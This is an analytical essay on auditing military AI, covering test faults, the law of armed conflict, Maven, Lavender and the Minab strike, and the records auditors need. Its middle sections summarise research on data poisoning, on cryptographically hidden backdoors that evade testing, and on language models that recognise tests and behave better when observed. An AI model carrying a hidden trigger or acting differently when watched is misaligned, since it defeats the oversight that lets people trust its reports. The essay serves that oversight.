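A recent speech recognition experiment produced a more extreme result than the original experiments. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech model six times with different seeds. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the usual source, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. A buyer who chose the run with the best score on the usual source would have chosen the one that did worst on the other collection.

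Underspecification also affects individual cases under familiar conditions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in some starting weights. All but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their group. Yet a patient's diagnosis could depend on which model a hospital installed. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one group, for blood cells, to 50% in another, for breast ultrasound.

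If a target-recognition model behaved like this, a random number could determine whether it classified a particular truck as a launcher. That would be hard to defend after a strike, even if the model's average score was excellent.

Inspecting the training data won't reveal the problem, because all the copies share the same data, and inspecting the weights rarely helps. More testing helps if it covers the new conditions and uses the exact copy that will go into service. Developers can also train several copies and have a person review the cases on which they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this improved reliability, but it can't catch errors that all the copies share. This method is also much more practical for a small detector than for a large language model, which costs too much to train 50 times.

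### Leaked test data

Suppose 200 of the detector's 400 test images had leaked into its training set, and it got all 200 right. It could then score 95% overall by finding only 180 of the batteries in the other 200 images. Its miss rate on new images would be about 10%, twice the rate in the test report.

Comparing the training and test sets will find exact copies, but near-copies cause more trouble. Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost identical, so splitting a collection at random puts near-copies in both sets. The standard test set of the newer vehicle collection is a random 30% of the images, which may be one reason why Shaya's network scored 90.8% on it but did badly on new scenes.

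Medical researchers avoid a similar overlap by keeping all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Zech and colleagues did for two of their three hospital systems. The data from the third, Indiana, had no patient identifiers, so they used those X-rays only for outside testing of the pneumonia models. To do the same, a military developer would need to know which frames came from the same flight or showed the same launcher.

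With commercial language and vision models, the buyer usually can't compare the files. Suppliers train these models on enormous collections of data, often gathered from the public web, that may well include published tests. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as showing that large models often appear to succeed on unfamiliar kinds of data only because of such contamination.

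Information about a test can also leak into a system when no test image enters its training data. If developers keep adjusting a system until it passes in one place, they fit it to that place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but checked only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning there could make it worse in the tropics, although its training data covered them. The paper adds that such failures are hard to detect because the models are partly opaque.

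The best remedy is an independent test set that the supplier has never seen, though it becomes less useful each time the supplier learns the results. Inspecting the model is a weak alternative, since a model that has memorised an image can give the same answer as one that recognises the launcher in it.

### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

Unlike leaks, which are usually accidents, data poisoning is a deliberate change to part of the training data, made to alter how the finished model behaves. The altered model may behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor. An ordinary test probably won't include the trigger, so the score stays as good as before.

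*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger training sets did not make models harder to poison, even though they diluted the poisoned material. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At each size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents.

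For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Random spot checks would be close to useless for finding them. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly 1 in 620,000 would be poisoned. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. Automated searches could cover far more text, but the auditor would need some idea of what to search for.

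Souly and colleagues tested a simple, harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's best, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a frontier model or to subtler behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, which is how a defence contractor would usually adapt a commercial model. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the original training data, so checking every example is more realistic, at least if the contractor knows who supplied each one.

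A dishonest supplier can do more than an outsider who can only tamper with some of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model that sorts inputs into categories can give it hidden behaviour. Anyone with a secret key can then change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Without the key, no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the tampered model and the honest one differ, so the two get the same test score.

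For some fairly simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can distinguish the tampered version from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. This stronger result does not show that the same is possible for the large networks that armed forces buy. The result about querying is much more general, and it means that an armed force that can only submit inputs and read outputs has to trust whoever trained the model.

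*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since shown a limit to this pessimism. If hidden behaviour entered a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender can work out the rule that sets it off, given full access to the model and as many representative examples of the trigger as the attacker used. The proof is that if training could teach the model the rule from those examples, the same training can teach it to the defender. In experiments on four language models, the defender's reconstruction of three published kinds of backdoor was right 80% to 88% of the time, about as often as the backdoors worked properly.

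The examples are hard to get. The defenders in those experiments had thousands, but an air force that only suspects its detector was poisoned would probably have none. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches the model for likely triggers. It produced good enough examples when the trigger was simple, but failed in most runs when the trigger was most complex. Access to the weights therefore helps against poisoned data, but doesn't guarantee protection by itself. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to a supplier who tampers with the model in other ways.

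### Language models that recognise a test

A language model can detect signs in a prompt that its situation is artificial and behave differently as a result, even if no one designed it to. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model often identified contrived scenarios as tests in its responses. When its researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in the same year that models were less likely to take hidden, forbidden actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

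A model can recognise a test without being deceptive. A scenario may be so implausible that any careful reader would remark on it, and for many tasks, such as summarising a report, recognising the test may make no difference to the answer. It matters most when testers want to know how a model behaves unobserved, because good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of that.

Military tests could easily have this flaw. Staff testing a planning assistant might give it invented countries, a tidy briefing and a crisis that arrives on schedule. The model might recognise a safety test and act more cautiously than it would in a real crisis, or treat the exercise as a game and recommend an escalation it would otherwise avoid. Either way, more exercises of this kind would give a more precise measure of its behaviour in exercises, but not in a real crisis.

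Tests that closely resemble real work are more informative. Where secrecy allows, testers can reuse requests from earlier operations and compare the results with the model's behaviour in service. Reading the model's reasoning reveals that it has recognised a test only when the reasoning mentions this. Anthropic's experiment suggests that examining the model's internal activity can show more, but this requires access to the weights, and the methods are still imperfect. The training data might show that a model was trained on material about common tests, but not whether this affects its behaviour.

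### Which checks find which faults

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, which lets them submit any input and see the output. Auditors can use this access to see what a model does, and can apply the same method to very different models. But Cen and Alur accept that it can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. An auditor limited to queries would have a reasonable chance of finding a shortcut but very little chance of finding a well-hidden backdoor.

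| Fault | More testing | Inspecting the data | Inspecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes, if tests separate the feature from the target | Often, if someone suspects the right feature | Sometimes, with the same condition |
| Underspecification | Yes, in the new conditions or by comparing copies | No, because the copies share their data | Rarely |
| Leaked test data | Yes, with a new and secret test | Yes, with both sets, though near-copies are harder to find | Weak evidence |
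| Poisoned data | Unlikely without the trigger | Possible, but a few hundred documents are easy to miss | Sometimes, given enough examples of the trigger |
| Backdoor planted by the trainer | Can be infeasible | Fails if the data are clean | Provably fails for some simple models |
| Test recognition | Only if tests resemble real use | Little help | Partly, with imperfect methods |

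## Why do law and responsibility call for more than good performance?

A detector with none of these faults could still lead an air force into an unlawful attack. It might correctly mark a missile launcher in a hospital courtyard, or one that has stood outside a museum for ten years. Both detections would count as successes in a test report, because both objects are launchers. But whether anyone may attack them depends on international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war.

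The argument that armed forces need more than a good score runs like this:

1. Any use of force must be lawful, and identifiable people must answer for it.
2. Whether an attack is lawful depends on distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular setting.
3. A performance score measures how often a system's outputs match the right answers in a test. It does not directly measure any of those three things.
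4. So a high score cannot show that a particular use is lawful, or who should answer for an error.

Scores still matter, since a commander who relied on a detector that was wrong half the time would struggle to defend the decision. The argument so far also doesn't show that auditability would supply what scores lack. That depends on whether records of a system and its use can establish lawfulness and responsibility where a score can't, and most of the serious disagreement is about this question.

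### What makes an attack lawful

The principle of distinction requires militaries to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Whether an object is a military objective depends on what it contributes to military action at the time, so a launcher in a museum doesn't qualify, even if it looks identical from the air to a working launcher that does.

Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The detector's output includes neither the harm nor the advantage, so someone has to estimate how many people are in the hospital and how much the air force would gain by destroying this battery today.

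Precautions include taking constant care to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to check the target, and choosing weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so planners with a week to prepare have to check more than a crew under fire.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US special forces raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the failure was in deciding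 who was inside it, which a score for finding vehicles doesn't measure.

The law also judges a decision by what the people making it could expect at the time, whereas a performance score measures only the outcome. An attack that unexpectedly kills civilians may be lawful, while a reckless attack may be unlawful even if it happens to kill only soldiers.

But the law doesn't demand as much technical knowledge as some advocates of transparency suggest. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, points out that the law does not expressly require weapons to be reliable, or soldiers to understand how they work. Soldiers don't have to study wound ballistics before firing a rifle. Commanders still need to know what a system can and can't do in order to take precautions, since they can't choose the least harmful weapon without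 some idea of each one's effects. For the missile-battery detector, this means knowing how it behaves when targets are camouflaged or in a town, and perhaps nothing about its weights.

Liivoja also distinguishes responsibility, which concerns the breach of an obligation and its legal consequences, from accountability, a looser term for having to explain and justify one's conduct. A state is responsible for its own breaches whether or not it used software. It must also search for and try people accused of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and act against lesser violations, for example through administrative inquiries. It can hardly fulfil these duties if nobody can find out who relied on what.

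### Legal review of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon or whether its effects are indiscriminate by nature. They consider the weapon's expected use, so their approval doesn't make every later attack lawful, just as approving a rifle doesn't make it lawful for a soldier to murder someone with it.

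The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. According to Assaad and Dorsey (2025) in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, the duty arguably binds them anyway as customary law. The United States reviews its weapons, but according to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, it discloses its review process and not the reviews of particular weapons.

The first problem AI raises is one of scope. Software that proposes targets doesn't fire anything, so lawyers can disagree about whether it is a weapon, means or method of warfare. A commercial language model that a headquarters bought to summarise documents is even less obviously one.

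Developers might retrain the detector with pictures of camouflaged batteries the day after lawyers approve it. Assaad and Dorsey want continuous or repeated reviews because machine-learning models can change after deployment, and Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, also sees a need for an iterative process. This problem is manageable in many cases, because a fielded model often keeps the same weights until somebody replaces them, so reviewers can at least know when it changed. Deciding which changes require a new legal review is harder. A new display font needn't require one, but a new class of target should. An armed force could write such triggers into the original approval, though it would have to think of them in advance.

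A system's use can also change while much of its software stays the same, as happened with Maven. It began as a tool for analysing video. US forces were using it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined the data feeds in one display. In the 2019 Baghdadi raid, a Maven detection contributed to a decision to strike.

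The system did far more in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior US officials, it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which also takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

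Assaad and Dorsey attribute Maven's move into targeting to experiments by its operators, a kind of change they call "intention creep". Such changes matter because an approval covers the use that the reviewers had in mind. Reviewers of a video-analysis tool would reasonably have wanted to know how often it missed vehicles. If the tool ranks targets, they would also want to know whether the ranking accounts for a school next to a target, and how often staff reject its suggestions. The United States doesn't publish individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether lawyers reviewed Maven again as its use expanded.

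### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about AI targeting concerns two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Much of the commentary mixes what journalists reported, what Israel denies and what outside experts infer.

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups, reportedly on a scale of 1 to 100 (Responsible Statecraft). Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which relied on several sources within Israeli intelligence (Fortune, 2024).

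Those sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. If that is true, the army relied on a performance score in the way criticized above. With a 10% error rate, a list of 10,000 people would include about 1,000 with no such affiliation. Even a correct rating would not settle whether someone could lawfully be targeted, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so a person affiliated with it could be a clerk rather than a fighter.

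In a statement quoted by Dawn, the Israel Defense Forces said they do not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. They called their information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts must independently examine each target. They also rejected "outright" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

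These two accounts conflict over whether any system rates people at all. In both, software supplies information and a person approves the target, but they differ on how substantial the person's check was. Records of what analysts saw and how long they spent on each target could settle much of this second disagreement.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to the IDF putting speed ahead of accuracy, but concedes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems. Assaad and Dorsey argue on legal grounds that Lavender and Gospel could in principle meet the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the problem lies mainly in how the military used them.

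For example, reviewers might approve a system like Gospel as one source among several, for analysts who have time to check its suggestions. An analyst with ten suggestions to check in a ten-hour day has an hour for each. If commanders then want 200 a day, the analyst has three minutes for each. The software, its score and its legal approval stay the same, but the analyst can no longer do most of the checking that made its use lawful. Assaad and Dorsey rely on the same contested reports as everyone else, so their argument is better evidence of what a review can miss than of what happened in Gaza.

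### The case for judging by results

The opposing view is that good results are enough. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in a 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies moods. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that they help. Plausible theories have also led doctors to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argued that insisting on explanations could cause deaths if it led hospitals to turn down a more accurate system.

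People are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a targeting officer's brain to see how they reached a decision, and the officer's own account may be sincere but wrong. Armed forces handle this by training people, testing them, and monitoring their performance. It seems odd to hold software to a higher standard, especially if it makes fewer mistakes.

Human error supports this view. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard base, and the analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. A program that compared old and new images or searched the web might have prevented the disaster. US Central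 Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Delaying a safer system can also kill civilians. Suppose an air force's present method kills 10 civilians in every 100 strikes, and a new system would cut that to 6. If the air force carries out 500 strikes while it waits for better documentation, it kills 20 civilians whom it could have spared. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions in choosing their methods, so they may have a duty to use a safer system if one is available.

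### What each side has to defend

The medical comparison is a good argument against requiring explanations, but not against requiring audits. Regulators approve drugs with unknown mechanisms, but they also inspect trial data and factories, and manufacturers have to trace batches and report side effects. Doctors can trust these drugs partly because so much else about them is open to inspection. London wanted to limit medical AI systems to the tasks for which they had been validated. Maven's history shows how easily the use of a military system can expand beyond such a limit.

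A results-first approach also depends on good results. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures that The Intercept published with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. In the two years before Maven reached Somalia, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, about a third more deaths per strike.

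This doesn't show that Maven made things worse. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied to strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm. The same lack of disclosure also undermines claims that Maven saved lives. To defend the results-first view, its supporters need a comparison of civilian harm in similar strikes with and without the system. That requires records of which strikes used it and what happened afterwards, so even they need some of the paperwork.

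They also have to choose the right result to measure. If the new system in the example cut deaths from 10 to 6 per 100 strikes, but let the air force carry out twice as many strikes, total deaths would rise by 20%. Albergotti, who is sympathetic to automation, raises this possibility too. Some military decisions have no result that anyone could check. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue that when AI advises a government on whether to go to war, failure is unfalsifiable, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

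The reply about human opacity is more mixed. Investigators can question an officer, compare the answers with other evidence, and punish wrongdoing, none of which makes much sense for a model. A supporter of judging by results could accept this and say that the commander answers for the strike, whatever software was involved, which is broadly right in law. But a court deciding whether a commander was at fault will usually consider what the commander knew or should have known. If nobody recorded the system's limits or told the commander about them, the commander may have a good defence, and it may be hard to hold anyone else to account.

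One weakness in the case for auditability is that better records may not change what people do. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the warnings were available but did not prevent the deaths. Those who want more documentation have to show that it would prevent some errors, or at least let somebody assign responsibility for them, and that this is worth the delay.

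Gradual deployment would ease the conflict. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends approving a system's lower-risk functions first while testing continues on the rest. It also recommends comparing each system with the available alternatives, which is much of what the results-first side asks for. An air force could use the detector to direct reconnaissance flights now, and wait for fuller evidence before using its detections in target lists. That seems more sensible than withholding a useful tool altogether, provided somebody enforces the limits.

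### After a mistaken strike

The facts about Minab are still in dispute. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump had earlier said "I don't think it was us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

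An investigation would need to establish several things that no test before deployment could have supplied:

- Where the target came from. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Albergotti's account was that it probably came from a target list built up over decades. Both could be true if Maven drew on that list.
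- Which data people relied on, and what was missing. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. A detector's score would be the same wherever that note was stored.
- Who checked the target. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. When The New York Times (2026) reported on the early inquiry, people briefed on it still didn't know who had failed to verify the data.
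- What else the military could feasibly have done. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that it clearly did not take all feasible precautions. Some of the relevant choices were made far from the targeting staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help draw up lists of schools and other sites to avoid, Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- What the software contributed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon inquiry found AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing factor, which is hard to square with the earlier claim that only people were to blame. To resolve this, investigators would need to know what the system displayed, which version was running, and what the staff did with its output.

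Outside investigators cannot ask for any of this until they know that AI was involved. Maven's role in the Baghdadi raid became public only in 2026, seven years after the strike on Barakat's vehicle.

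## What records and access would an auditor need?

An auditor would need records of the data, the model and its use in the field, and enough access to the system to check that those records are true. Even when investigators know that AI was involved in a strike, they can reconstruct only what somebody recorded. Most of the useful records have to be made before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reliably remember three years later why they labeled a blurred shape as a launcher.

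### Records of the data

Military data can pass through many hands. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024) lists steps that include collection, cleaning, labelling, storage, transfer, archiving and deletion, and an error can enter at almost any of them. For the missile-battery detector, an auditor would want to follow each training image back to the sensor that took it:

- Source and collection conditions. These are the sensor, flight, date, place, altitude and weather, and the reason someone collected the image. The flight number helps an auditor find near-copies shared by the training and test sets.
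- Labels. The developers should keep every labeller's answer, the guide the labellers followed, and a note of any other intelligence they had. If only the majority vote survives, a launcher that three people recognised looks the same in the file as one that two people guessed at and the third rejected.
- Transformations. Developers crop, resize, brighten and compress images. A tight crop removes the access road beside a battery and a loose one keeps it, which could decide whether the model learns a shortcut.
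- Versions. Developers add and remove images over time, so the auditor needs to know which ones were in the set when they trained each model.
- Coverage. The auditor needs counts of images by condition, to compare with the operational design domain.

Agreement rates between labellers need careful interpretation because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two labellers each call 90% of objects harmless. Even if they picked the other 10% at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% would be poor.

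The TAID Working Group calls a dataset complete if it meets stated criteria for covering the operational design domain, and representative if its mix of conditions resembles the one the system will encounter. A dataset in which half the images show snow might be complete, but it would not represent a country with three weeks of snow a year. Completeness is hard to achieve because the dataset must cover combinations of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three kinds of camouflage and two sensors make 120 combinations. A set of 12,000 images has an average of 100 for each combination, but it may well have no images from the older sensor of netted launchers in a snowy town.

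### Hashes and their limits

Hashes can identify data files as well as models. Changing a single pixel of an image gives it a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. An auditor who has the hashes from the day of training can therefore check whether the images now on file are the ones the developers used.

This fails if someone can alter both the images and the list of hashes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and other allied agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and each lasting change to an image, even a crop, becomes a new entry. Developers should verify the ledger's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort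 the run and audit the whole database.

Hashes are especially useful for data from the web. Some large public datasets link to other people's websites, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. According to the guidance, poisoning a dataset this way costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curators recorded a hash for each item, users can discard any item that has changed.

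But a hash can't show that the data were right to begin with. If a labeller mistakes a lorry for a launcher before the developers hash the file, the file will still pass every later hash check.

### Records of the model

For each version of the model, an auditor would want the training code, the settings (including random seeds), the dataset version, the weights and the test results. The test report should include the hash of the model tested. Otherwise the 95% score in the contract file may come from a version that the developers have since replaced.

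An auditor would need a model's weights as well as its training recipe, because retraining with the same data and seed may produce a slightly different model if processors add up numbers in a different order. The TAID Working Group's definition of reproducibility allows for such differences, provided someone has specified how similar the results must be. A small detector's weights might take up a few hundred megabytes, so an air force could keep every version at very little cost.

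Developers rarely build a model from scratch. If the supplier adapted a commercial model, the record should identify that model and any model it came from, because a fault can pass from one to the next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants the developers of such models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This leaves a large gap, because an attack can need only a few poisoned documents, and the developer may not have detected them.

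A description of the model alone also leaves out much of the system around it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK defence guidance treats model cards, which are short standard descriptions of models, as insufficient and calls for data cards and system cards too. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says this requirement has not yet become concrete contract terms, so a supplier may have no contractual duty to keep the old version for comparison.

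### Records of use

For each alarm, the log should contain the image as the model received it, the model's output and score, the threshold, the state of the other software, and the operator's response. The original image isn't enough, since a weak radio link may have degraded it before it reached the model. With the scores and later findings on whether each alarm was correct, an auditor can check whether alarms at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

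Records of how long an operator spent on each image help an auditor tell whether the operator checked the detector's output or just clicked to approve it. Records of overrides also help, because an operator who rejects nothing for a month either has a very accurate detector or has stopped checking.

An auditor needs a longer log for language models, because much of what shapes their answers lies outside the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these influences, including hidden instructions, filters, tools, memory and the sources the model searches. It uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to these settings that make earlier audit results out of date. For example, a planning assistant could give different advice after someone updates its database, even though the model's hash stays the same.

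### The Pentagon's checklist

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a voluntary checklist that covers much of what an auditor would need. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) presents the checklist as part of the effort to put the department's ethical principles into practice. One of the checklist's six activities is "Log for Traceability".

The questions are in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. On provenance, project teams have to consider whether they plan to document where the data came from, why they were collected, who collected and labelled them, and how they were changed. CDAO also asks how the team records cleaning, whether biases could have affected the labels, and whether the ground truth is accessible. For the detector, the last question is whether anyone can ever confirm that a shape in a photograph was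 a launcher.

CDAO asks about a traceability matrix, a table that links each model version to its verification and validation results. It also wants teams to consider access for model auditing when writing purchase requirements, and to budget with the supplier for documentation and routine audits. For systems in service, CDAO asks whether the team logs failures, how it will find their root causes, and how it will audit the sensors, data, model, infrastructure and users.

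The list is good, partly because it brings up auditors' access before anyone signs the contract, when the buyer has the most leverage. But the questions are poorly framed, because a team can truthfully answer that it plans to document provenance without having a record for a single image. The labelling questions also leave out what happened when labellers disagreed.

### What each kind of access can establish

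Records are claims by the people who built or used the system. To check them, an auditor needs some access to the system itself, and what the auditor can conclude depends on the kind of access.

An auditor would naturally start with the training data, but Cen and Alur explain why the data aren't enough to establish how a model behaves. The same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and chance, as happened with Google's 50 image-recognition copies. An auditor who finds few snowy images has good reason to suspect the detector will struggle in snow, but has to test it to find out. Strict rules about data are easy to get around for the same reason. A supplier could meet a rule that 10% of images must show snow by adding thousands of frames from one winter flight.

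The training code and settings show what the developers rewarded. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur report that Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and suggest that an earlier audit of the objective might have made the company justify its choice. An auditor could also ask the detector's developers to justify how they weighted its errors. If they penalised a missed battery five times as heavily as a false alarm, they should expect the detector to mistake more lorries for batteries.

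Black-box access gives direct evidence about the particular model in service. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. They add that people can misreport how they choose when a hiring process is audited, while the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong for language models that recognise tests, and for any system whose settings in the field differ from those in the audit.

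White-box access lets an auditor use interpretability methods to look for the causes of a behaviour, such as highlighting the parts of an image that raised the score or suppressing some of a language model's internal activity. As of late 2026, these methods can't fully explain why a large model produced a given answer, so failing to find a hidden behaviour is weak evidence that there is none. Interpretability also can't show who chose the labels or accepted the risk, because that information isn't in the weights.

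*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing an AI system from auditing the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. To audit the controls, an auditor needs documents and interviews. For example, the release form for a retrained detector might contain two signatures, but an interview might reveal that the second officer was on leave that week and signed afterwards. People can misremember or lie, so interviews are most useful when the auditor can compare the answers with logs.

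| Access | Good evidence of | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps, leaks, doubtful labels | What the model learned from them |
| Training code and settings | What the developers rewarded | How the finished model behaves |
| Black-box | Behaviour on the inputs tried | Causes, intentions, rare triggers |
| White-box | Some causes of behaviour, and whether the model file is the right one | Why people made their choices |
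| Documents and interviews | Who decided what, and on what grounds | Whether the system behaves as described |

The result of an audit also depends on which side has the burden of proof, as Cen and Alur show by treating an audit as a statistical test. Suppose the contract lets the detector miss at most 5% of batteries, and an auditor tests it on 100 new images. If the auditor presumes that the detector complies, and accepts no more than a 5% risk of failing a compliant one, the detector fails only if it has at least 10 misses. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, and accepts the same risk of passing a non-compliant one, the detector passes only if it has no more than one miss. A detector with two to nine misses would therefore pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

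The burden of proof also affects the records. Suppliers have good reason to keep evidence if they have to prove compliance, but little reason to hand it over if they pass unless someone proves a fault.

### Four levels of assurance

Buyers of commercial language models also need to know how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in the findings, so a high-assurance audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor.

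| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs and data, interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
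| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

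Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Only the first level was achievable in January 2026. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of that year, and thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. One reason to doubt this timetable is that the third level includes comprehensive interpretability research.

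Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposal openly acknowledges that a favourable report can mislead. An auditor may examine a company's public product while the company supplies a government agency with a customised version that has different safeguards. An armed force that bought the customised version would learn little from the report on the public one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

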